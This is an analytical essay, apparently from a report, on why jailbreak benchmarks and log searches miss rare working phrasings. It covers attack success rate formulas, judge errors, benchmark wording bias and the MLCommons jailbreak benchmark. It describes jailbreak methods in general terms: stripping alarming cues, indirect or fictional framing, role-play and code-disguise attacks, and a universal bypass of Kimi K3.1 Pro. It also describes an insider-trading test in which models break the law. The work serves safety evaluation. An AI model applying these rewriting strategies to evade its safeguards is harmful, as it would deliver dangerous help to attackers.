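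A hand-checked count is much lower. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used WildChat as a source of harmless queries from 2023, so they searched it for jailbreaks to remove. They ran the prompts through a small open model and read the roughly 1,200 that produced toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks and kept 19,650 prompts as benign, which puts the share of jailbreaks at about 0.3%. This is a minimum because they didn't read prompts whose answers looked harmless.

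More recent figures cover harmful answers from any cause. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a model grade samples of ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, it flagged disallowed content about violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 answers, and about non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the figures were 35.2 and 31.0. Some of these answers may have followed jailbreaks, and others may be ordinary lapses. A phrasing that always worked and had a *q* of one in a million would add only 0.1 per 100,000, too little to notice in any of these figures.

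The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Anyone looking for jailbreaks has a reason to be in one of those groups, so the rate across all traffic could be higher.

Jailbreak attempts in public logs look much like other conversations. Creo and colleagues compared them with ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability, and found a negligible difference in 33 of 36 comparisons. They infer that human ingenuity sets a practical limit on jailbreaks. The evidence is weaker for rare phrasings, because a short, plain sentence can score as simple on every measure and still be one that almost nobody would write. The finding does suggest that waiting for users to stumble on unusual attacks will leave many of them untested, and Creo and colleagues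 acknowledge that researchers might go further than users do.

### How developers search their logs

No company can have people read every conversation, so the search for misuse starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares digital fingerprints of content with those of known material. Reviewers then assess the flagged accounts and conversations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the company focuses on patterns of behaviour by threat actors rather than isolated exchanges. This is a sensible way to find persistent attackers, but a new phrasing that works on the first try may leave only one isolated exchange. Blocklists and hash-matching can't detect the phrasing until someone has identified it.

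The volume of traffic is another obstacle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second. At a billion queries a day, even the 0.05% that the full system flagged would come to 500,000 exchanges. These would be an unknown mixture of real attempts and false alarms, and they wouldn't include any phrasing that the classifier missed.

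Piet and colleagues built a method for finding jailbreaks that existing detectors miss. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful answer, separates the harmful question from the text around it, and tests whether that surrounding text also draws answers to ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the method labels the prompt a jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

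That works for the reusable jailbreaks Piet and colleagues were looking for. But a jailbreak that unlocks only one kind of harm would fail the test by design. A jailbreak that depends on the exact wording of the original question would also fail, because the test replaces that question. Their dataset has a similar bias. They gathered 2,674 prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, removed 1,036 as single-purpose role play, and ultimately kept about 900.

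Developers can also use old logs to test a new model before release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the final answer and had the new model write its own. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming is still necessary for those failures. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

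The practical limit can be well above 3/*N*. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of its traffic for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 233,000, but they claimed only 1 in 35,000. They assumed their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for the chance of missing any of up to ten such behaviours. A search for new phrasings faces both problems, and a reviewer may need to see several examples before noticing their shared wording.

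Replaying logs has another weakness when the user is an attacker, because the logged prompts were written in response to the old model. The attacker might have tried something else if the new model had refused differently. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary tests, but those tests measured overall rates of misbehaviour in ordinary traffic.

### When a rare phrasing spreads

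A phrasing can stay rare for months and then become much more common in a day. Suppose it normally appears 100 times in 100 million daily queries, and then someone posts it on a forum and 10,000 people paste it into the model once each. Its *q* rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 queries from that day's traffic would have a 95% chance of including it, up from 3% the day before. The earlier bound was correct for the earlier traffic, but it didn't limit how common the phrasing could become later.

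People do share jailbreaks in this way. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents 609 test prompts built from conversations that users of a Korean forum had posted themselves. Many of the conversations show attempts to test or play games with a chatbot. Piet and colleagues tracked the popularity of 76 jailbreaks through 2023, using 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. They had no record of how often people used each one, so they simulated it. Half the simulated users favoured the prompts with the most votes, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. In the simulation, different jailbreaks dominated at different times.

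Detectors trained on old jailbreaks therefore go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data. It initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the overall miss rate at about 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. This worked because the popular jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues warn that retraining this way would fail against a completely new kind of jailbreak.

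Publicity also makes a phrasing-specific jailbreak easier to stop. The working copies in the logs will be nearly identical, so a simple text match can catch most of them. A phrasing that stays within a small group is harder to find. If 20 people each use it ten times a day, it can work every time and still account for only 200 of the 100 million daily queries, or two per million.

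## How can a safety score stay low while a working phrasing exists?

Ordinary traffic rarely turns up a rare phrasing, so developers rely on tests, and most tests end in an attack success rate (ASR). If a tester sends *n* requests and collects one answer *yᵢ* to each request *xᵢ*, then

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*),

where *J* equals 1 if the judge counts the answer as a harmful success and 0 if it does not. A tester who allows up to *K* attempts at each request, and counts the request if any attempt succeeds, reports

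ASR@*K* = (1/*n*) × Σ max{*J*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*₁), …, *J*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢK*)}.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. A request for which one of 100 attempts succeeds adds as much to ASR@100 as a request for which all 100 succeed.

Neither formula shows which wordings the tester tried, how the answers might have varied, or how often the judge was wrong. Any of these can keep the score low while a working phrasing exists.

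### A model that fails on every request and usually scores zero

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, each with 1,000 possible wordings. For every request, one wording always draws a harmful answer and the other 999 never do. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.1%. If a request counts as broken when any of its wordings works, the rate is 100%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a score of this second kind, ensemble ASR, which counts a request as broken if any of several variants of an attack succeeds.

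Few testers would run all 100,000 prompts. If they send each request once, in a wording picked at random, the chance of missing every working phrasing is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten such tests will therefore give an ASR of zero. The rest will overstate the ASR, because even one success in 100 requests gives a score of 1%, ten times the true average.

| What the tester tries for each request | Expected score |
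|---|---|
| One random wording | 0.1% (but exactly 0% in nine tests out of ten) |
| 10 different wordings, any success counts | 1% |
| 100 different wordings, any success counts | 10% |
| 500 different wordings, any success counts | 50% |
| All 1,000 wordings, any success counts | 100% |

The average and worst-case attack success rates (ASRs) don't show whether the same wording works across requests. Suppose each of the 100 requests is written in the same 1,000 styles, and only one style works for each request. The average ASR is 0.1% and the worst case is 100%, regardless of which styles work. If the same style works for every request, that style has an ASR of 100%, and the developer can stop all the successful attacks by blocking it. If a different style works for each request, no style has an ASR above 1%, and blocking one style protects only one request.

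Real attacks show both gaps. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two known attacks with varied settings, running each version on 100 harmful requests. One attack, which disguises the request in a code, had 36 versions.

| Model | Mean of 36 versions | Best single version | Any of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
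| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Reporting only the best version would overstate the typical result about fivefold on Mistral-7B, yet still miss 19 of the 100 requests that some version could unlock. The second attack, in which another model revises the prompt, varied less. Its nine versions averaged 40% on Mistral-7B and the best reached 69%, but for 88% of requests, at least one version succeeded. These are small open models, and the versions differ in more than phrasing, but average success across phrasings can likewise be much lower than the share of requests that at least one phrasing unlocks.

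The gap is wider still for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a current model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) describes a test of the model by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. When the testers asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they used one short piece of text, the same for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The text worked in every threat domain they tested, which makes it a universal jailbreak. The two rates don't show how much of the text someone could change before it stopped working, so the jailbreak may or may not also depend on exact phrasing. A benchmark of only direct requests would have given the model a score close to 0.3%.

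### Asking again in the same words

A test can also miss a failure after choosing the right wording, because it collects only one answer. If the prompt has elicitation probability *p*, then *K* independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

This chance grows with *K*, although the prompt is no more effective on the last attempt than on the first.

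Some testers also make results easier to reproduce by setting the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, to zero. The software then always picks the most likely next piece of text (deterministic decoding), so a prompt that draws a harmful answer 30% of the time in ordinary use may draw a refusal in every test. Answers can still vary at this setting. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) put 20 harmless questions to two commercial models ten times each at a temperature of zero. Repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

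Randomness can change ASR@*K* a lot while barely changing the ordinary ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models from 2023 and drew 49 answers to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of decoding settings. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness had lowered *p* for many prompts and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but even a small *p* often produces at least one success in 49 attempts.

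For the same reason, a tester can't put the average success rate into the formula as *p*. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of single attempts. The first does so with *p* = 0.2 on every request, so its ASR@50 is almost 100%. The second always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never answers the rest, so its ASR@50 is 20%, and more attempts won't raise it. When requests differ in difficulty, the tester has to apply the formula to each one and then average the results:

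ASR@*K* = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ].

Using the average *p* instead never gives too low a figure, and it can give one that is far too high.

Both versions fail if the attempts affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Someone repeating a prompt at temperature zero may get nearly the same answer every time and gain almost nothing from the repeats. An attacker whose account the provider suspends after ten attempts never makes the other 90.

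Repeating a wording that never works also doesn't raise the score. In the example with 1,000 wordings, 100 repeats of one random wording give an expected ASR@100 of 0.1%, whereas 100 different wordings give 10%. Both figures can correctly be called "ASR@100", so a reader needs to know whether the attempts were repeats or rewordings.

When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B 50 requests once each, all three of their judging methods recorded no harmful answers. When they asked each request 100 times in the same words, the share that got a harmful answer rose to 50%. A manual reading of the repeated answers, which they call informal, put the share at about 42%. The 50% could come from a *p* of about 0.7% on every request, or from a much higher *p* on half of them and zero on the rest.

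### Unequal numbers of attempts

ASR@*K* rises with *K*, so a comparison between attacks can reflect how many attempts each one had. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack's score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older attack had only one answer per request. With 392 attempts, a prompt with *p* = 0.01 succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

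They also gave Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, without changing the wording, and it gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the 17 had scored below 60%.

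Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that places it in a fictional scene, using Vicuna-7B, another model from 2023. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional scene 32% when rewriting could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the fictional scene got one answer. When rewriting got one search of up to five rounds and the fictional scene got five answers, rewriting succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scene 66%. The second test also changed the structure of the search, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the number of answers.

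He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, varied only the budget, which they defined as the number of calls to the model under attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that explores a branching set of prompts had a 60.5% success rate after five calls, compared with 43.5% for one that makes random small changes. After 100 calls, the random changes had the higher rate, 96.0% to 91.5%, so a developer who stopped testing at five calls would misjudge which attack is the greater threat.

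Their results also show that a low score against one attack doesn't rule out a high score against another. On one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, an automated attack failed on all 200 requests, with 100 calls allowed for each. Another succeeded on 97% of the same requests, using about seven calls on average. A red team with only the first attack would have made 20,000 calls and reported a success rate of zero. Both figures come from an automated judge, though, and such judges make mistakes.

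### When the judge is wrong

If a share *h* of the answers is truly harmful, the share that the judge flags is on average

TPR × *h* + FPR × (1 − *h*).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In the example with 100,000 prompts, *h* is 0.1%. A judge that catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce an ASR of 1.1%, and ten of every eleven recorded successes would be false alarms. A tester who checks a handful and finds only false alarms may dismiss the rest, including the harmful answers.

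Two systems' scores may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet their expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

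More attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with *f* = 1% and 50 attempts, the judge would record success on 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

The same problem could inflate the "any of the 36" column in Maple and colleagues' results, where a 1% false positive rate would add false successes on up to 30% of requests. It probably didn't on Mistral-7B, at least for some kinds of answer, because the judge recorded no successes among the 1,500 answers to 15 of the 36 versions.

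In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests. The choice of judge, meaning the method for deciding whether an attack succeeded, made the largest difference to the results. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a model, Qwen3-30B, which scores whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under Qwen3-30B. It ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

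The content of the answers explains much of the difference. When the researchers read the final 50 answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English, which aren't refusals but don't help an attacker.

Keyword matching overstated the danger in that case, but a judge can also understate it. The classifier recorded no successes in 150 cases for the fictional-scene attack, while Qwen3-30B recorded 56. The individual answers have no human labels, so it is unclear which count is more accurate. If Qwen3-30B was right, a developer who relied on the classifier would have found no failures for an attack that worked more than a third of the time.

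Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting, and some of the attacks used the same model to write or select their prompts. The three target models are small, two of them are from 2023, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. But the mistake of counting a back-translation as a success comes from the scoring rule and could happen with any model.

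*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four open models had given under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Using several judges at once didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

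That result probably understates how well judges do overall. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, and those misses would conceal a working phrasing. There is stronger evidence that judges exaggerate attack success. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

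### High scores from unreliable prompts

In May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues reported that a jailbreak prompt from a method with a published attack success rate (ASR) of 80% had worked on only five of ten attempts against its target. They say this observation prompted their study, but they don't give the details of a controlled test. The two figures are compatible, since an ASR can count a request as successful after one attempt works, whereas five out of ten is an estimate of *p*, the chance that a single prompt works on any given attempt.

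Their controlled experiments used four attacks, five open models and two judges. They counted a jailbreak only if all *K* evaluations gave a harmful verdict. If the evaluations are independent and each has probability *p* of a harmful verdict, the chance that all of them do is *p*ᴷ. For *p* = 0.5 and *K* = 10, that is about 0.1%, while the chance of at least one harmful verdict is 99.9%.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The best-performing attack fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge rather than to unreliable jailbreaks. One attack's ten-verdict score was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at zero. Some of the comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move the rate by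 ten points. A judge at temperature zero can also be consistently wrong.

Counting only repeated successes works well for finding jailbreaks that an attacker can depend on, but not for deciding whether a model is safe. A prompt that works one time in ten would almost never succeed in ten evaluations in a row, yet an attacker who can retry freely would need only about ten attempts on average.

### Better scores, and the case for averages

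Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish the success rate of every version of an attack they tried, along with the mean, the best version and the share of requests for which at least one version succeeded. For phrasing-specific jailbreaks, that last figure is the most important addition, because it counts a request even if 999 phrasings fail and only one works. But it covers only the phrasings someone tried. Testing more phrasings can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged, so it is a lower bound on the true worst case, and two laboratories can't compare their figures unless they searched equally hard.

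To make effort comparable across attacks, He and colleagues propose reporting ASR at every budget up to a shared limit. They count calls to the target model, because every attack must make them and outsiders can observe them, and count calls to any helper model separately. Nguyen and colleagues would also give the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack, and report how the chance of at least one confirmed failure grows with repeated use. (A later section covers forecasting that growth beyond the attempts made.) A call count alone doesn't distinguish repeats from rewordings, so a test for rare phrasings should also report the number of different wordings.

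Judges need their own tests, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack because the rates can differ. Schwinn and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. They also suggest collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a success. Neither step recovers harmful answers that the judge never flagged. People have to read a sample of the answers the judge passed to find those, and even if they find none in a sample of 300, the rule of three still allows for one harmful answer in every 100 that the judge passed.

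Averages are still useful. A model with one working phrasing in 1,000 and a model with 500 in 1,000 both get a worst-case score of 100%. Someone trying wordings at random would need about 500 attempts on average to break the first and about two to break the second. If a developer's changes turned the second model into the first, the worst-case score would stay the same, while the average would fall from 50% to 0.1%. Maple and colleagues similarly keep the mean because it shows how typical the best result is.

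An average is the right figure for predicting how many failures ordinary use will produce, as long as the average weights each wording by how often people use it. Equal weights for 1,000 wordings don't match the behavior of customers, who type a few of them constantly and most of them never, or of attackers, who stop searching when they find one that works. Maple and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the distribution behind any mean they report.

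## Which phrasings do benchmarks leave out?

Most benchmark authors try to cover many kinds of harm and word each request once, so they leave out most phrasings. They exclude even more unusual wordings through how they write, filter and publish their prompts.

### How a benchmark gets its wording

The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 still matter because later ones reuse their requests. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) has 520 harmful requests, most of them stated bluntly. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary to write harmful behaviours by hand. They modelled 200 of their 510 behaviours on AdvBench and a similar dataset. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 behaviours, 45 taken from these earlier collections and 55 written for the benchmark.

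People who write benchmark prompts from a list of forbidden acts tend to name the act in the prompt, because a request has to be clearly harmful before an answer to it can count as a failure. Someone who wants the answer has an incentive to make the harm less obvious.

Filtering out duplicates narrows the wording further. Chao and colleagues made every behaviour unique because many earlier datasets contained duplicates, which count the same request several times. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to another one, and only 207 remained after they removed close matches. But a filter that drops requests with the same meaning also drops paraphrases, which a test of phrasing needs. AdvBench's duplicates were little use for such a test because they repeated the same blunt style.

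A larger benchmark doesn't make up for a missing style. Suppose the prompts are a random sample of the styles that make up a share *w* of the harmful requests people really send, and a working phrasing always works. If the model refuses all *N* prompts, the rule of three limits the phrasing frequency to 3/*N* within those styles but sets no limit on the others. Among all harmful requests, the bound is

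*q* ≤ *w* × 3/*N* + (1 − *w*).

With *w* = 0.9 and *N* = 400, the bound is 10.7%. Raising *N* to 40,000 lowers it only to 10.0%. Adding 30 prompts in the missing styles to the original 400 would lower it to about 1.7%, at slightly lower confidence, if the model refused those too.

### The same requests without the blunt wording

Golchin and Wetter tested how much the benchmarks' scores depend on the style of the requests. They use the term "triggering cues" for expressions that are alarming either in themselves, such as "steal", or in context, such as "without getting caught". GPT-5.1, given eight examples that the researchers had written, rewrote each request to remove the cues while keeping the aim and details. The researchers then tested ten models on the originals and the rewrites.

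| Benchmark | Requests tested | Attack success rate, original wording | Attack success rate, first rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The rewriting was designed without using StrongREJECT, another benchmark from 2024. On AdvBench, GPT-4o answered none of the original requests and 81% of the rewrites. The answer rate rose from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the rewriting model was given its failed versions and could try again, success reached 90% to 100% on every model within three to five versions.

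An answer to a rewrite counted only if the judge, also GPT-5.1, found it both unsafe and practical for the original aim. On a sample of 100 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that cues drive most refusals, but besides changing the cues, their rewrites implied the aim instead of stating it and moved real situations into invented ones, such as a game world. No condition made only one of these changes. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* removed alarming words alone, refusals barely fell. The indirectness and the invented settings may therefore have caused much of the drop in refusals that Golchin and Wetter found.

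The missing phrasings in this case were common, since about four in five first rewrites succeeded. A dozen prompts in the same style would almost certainly have exposed the weakness. The study is good evidence that benchmarks can omit a whole group of phrasings that work, but it doesn't measure how many rare phrasings they miss.

The old benchmarks also have a fair defence. Mazeika and colleagues treated the behaviours in their benchmark as goals for 18 red-teaming methods, not as imitations of what attackers type. It is useful to test whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, and the result misleads only when someone takes it as evidence about disguised ones. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write so bluntly, but they compared the benchmarks with school maths problems rather than with logs of real attacks.

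### When the prompts become public

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its prompts, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of their behaviours as a test set and forbade tuning on them or on anything with the same meaning, but could not enforce this on companies. Chao and colleagues published successful attack prompts and suggested using them as a first dataset for training models to resist jailbreaks.

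Such training can make a model safer. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against automated attacks and reported better resistance to a wide range of them. But the score on the published prompts no longer shows how far the improvement extends. If a developer cuts failures on 500 public prompts from 10% to zero, the failure rate on 500 new wordings of the same requests could be anywhere from zero to 10%, or higher, and the developer can find out only by testing those wordings.

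### An experiment on one published prompt

In January 2026, the research group Aithos Foundation reported that publishing a safety prompt might make models fail on it more often. The prompt it studied, from a November 2023 paper, gives an AI assistant the chance to trade illegally on inside information. Unlike an ordinary jailbreak, this scenario tests whether the assistant will break the law itself, but it can reveal the same sensitivity to wording.

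The group already had reason to suspect the wording mattered. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) had used the same scenario in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* and found that three models went from never breaking the law to breaking it 70% to 88% of the time after superficial changes.

Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes a new experiment with 200 variants of the prompt: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. The researchers ran each variant 100 times on each model and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model made the illegal trade. That many runs give a good estimate of each wording's elicitation probability *p*, which most benchmarks can't provide.

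| Pattern | Models | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in every wording | Claude Sonnet 4 | Zero throughout |
| Sensitivity to length | Llama 2 | Rose with length; the published prompt didn't stand out |
| Broad peak near the published prompt | Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Highest for the published prompt and variants of similar length |
| Sharp rise near the published prompt | Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | Near zero for much shorter variants; about 31% (Qwen 3) and over 85% (Llama 3.3) for the published prompt |

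The group suggests that the prompt was in the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, and that both models developed a blind spot around it. This is consistent with the timing, since both have training data from after the prompt's publication, and with the results, since they show the steepest rises. The timing only narrowly fits for Llama 3.3, because Google Cloud's *Llama 3.3 70B* page gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, one month after publication.

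Several of the results fit other explanations at least as well. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, although the researchers believe it couldn't have seen the prompt. They suggest that the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to draw out the violation well, which could equally be true for Qwen 3. The prompt became well known because GPT-4 often broke the law in response to it. Most changes to a prompt known for working are likely to make it work less well, whether or not a model has seen it.

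Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the original prompt, so the exact wording seems to matter less than the length or structure. Memorising the prompt should also have made the failure rate on its exact wording stand out from the rate on these variants. Llama 3.3 failed often on longer variants too, which looks partly like Llama 2's sensitivity to length. A much shorter variant can't keep every detail of the scenario, so it may put less pressure on the assistant to break the law.

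The experiment therefore shows that violation rates can peak near a published wording, but not that publication caused the peak. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same data, adding the published prompt to only one copy's data. An easier check would be to write several new scenarios, keep them private, and see whether models also fail most often near the scenarios' original wordings. If they do, contamination isn't needed to explain the pattern.

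A tester who used only the published prompt would have estimated Llama 3.3's violation rate at above 85%, while one who used only much shorter versions would have estimated it at near zero.

### The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tries to separate a model's response to plain requests from the effect of jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark. They kept only the prompts that at least two models answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 of the top 75 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories, for a total of 264 "seed" requests. They preferred short, direct and grammatical prompts that would be easy to transform.

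The first filter helps confirm that a prompt seeks something hazardous, but it also removes every request that all 12 models refused in its original wording. A rare phrasing that works would matter most for those requests.

The researchers sent the seeds to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, first as written and then transformed by 12 known jailbreak techniques. All 12 came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. Where a technique had several settings, the researchers chose the ones that had worked best on three models during development. They dropped one technique from the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it.

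The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe responses when the requests arrive as jailbreaks:

Resilience Gap = safe share (plain) − safe share (attacked).

Across all eight models, the safe share fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because the two versions used different models, seeds, attacks and judges. The three smaller models in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, while some of the larger models had smaller gaps that lowered the overall average.

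Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand the transformed prompts, or given disguised answers that the judge couldn't read. They may also have refused because they recognised the style of a known jailbreak. A model that did this would score well on published techniques but could still give unsafe answers to phrasings that didn't resemble them.

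The overall gap also hides large differences between attack types and between hazards. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several other categories had rates of 12.0% to 14.9%, little more than the 11.1% for plain requests. For violent crimes, the rate rose from 1.56% (three unsafe answers out of 192), the lowest starting rate of any hazard, to 16.67%. The effect of a rare phrasing would be even harder to see in the total. If every technique applies to every seed, each model receives 2,904 transformed prompts, so one successful phrasing raises its unsafe rate by about 0.03 percentage points.

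The judge's errors are another reason for caution. Compared with human labels, most of them made by one person working alone, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because they would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than average, so the error rates can't be used to correct the published scores. Maple, Yucel and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades but advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

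### Held-out prompts

One way to keep developers from training on a benchmark's prompts is to keep some of the prompts secret. MLCommons withholds the exact attacks and plans to draw future seeds from AILuminate's private test set instead of the public one. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a tester who sends a prompt to a company's servers has shown it to the company. MLCommons limited version 1.0 to open-weight models partly for this reason. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how varied the wording is, although MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised reviewers.

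If the same people write a benchmark's public and private prompts under the same rules and split them at random, both halves will leave out the same phrasings. A more demanding test would hold out whole families of wordings. For example, the public half might contain blunt requests and role play, while the private half puts the same requests as polite questions or passing remarks. If a model fails on 2% of the public prompts and 30% of the private ones, it has probably learned to refuse the public styles rather than the requests themselves. But polite questions may also be harder to refuse, so it would help to compare the model with one that never saw the public half.

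### Prompt sets that testers can renew

Another remedy is to replace the prompts regularly. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated this. They used existing attack methods against four small open models to turn HarmBench's 200 standard requests into a large pool of candidate prompts. They kept the 500 that got past the most of those models and used them to test ten others. Anyone can repeat the process when new models or attacks appear.

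The 500 prompts had an average attack success rate of 81.8% on the ten models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench. Both sets took their underlying requests from the same list, so most of the difference comes from how the prompts present them. Selection also mattered, because 500 prompts chosen at random from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time.

Choosing the strongest prompts produced a final set that covered only 77.5% of the 200 requests. A second method took the best prompt for every request, then filled the remaining places with the strongest of the rest. The resulting set covered all 200 requests and still succeeded 80.3% of the time.

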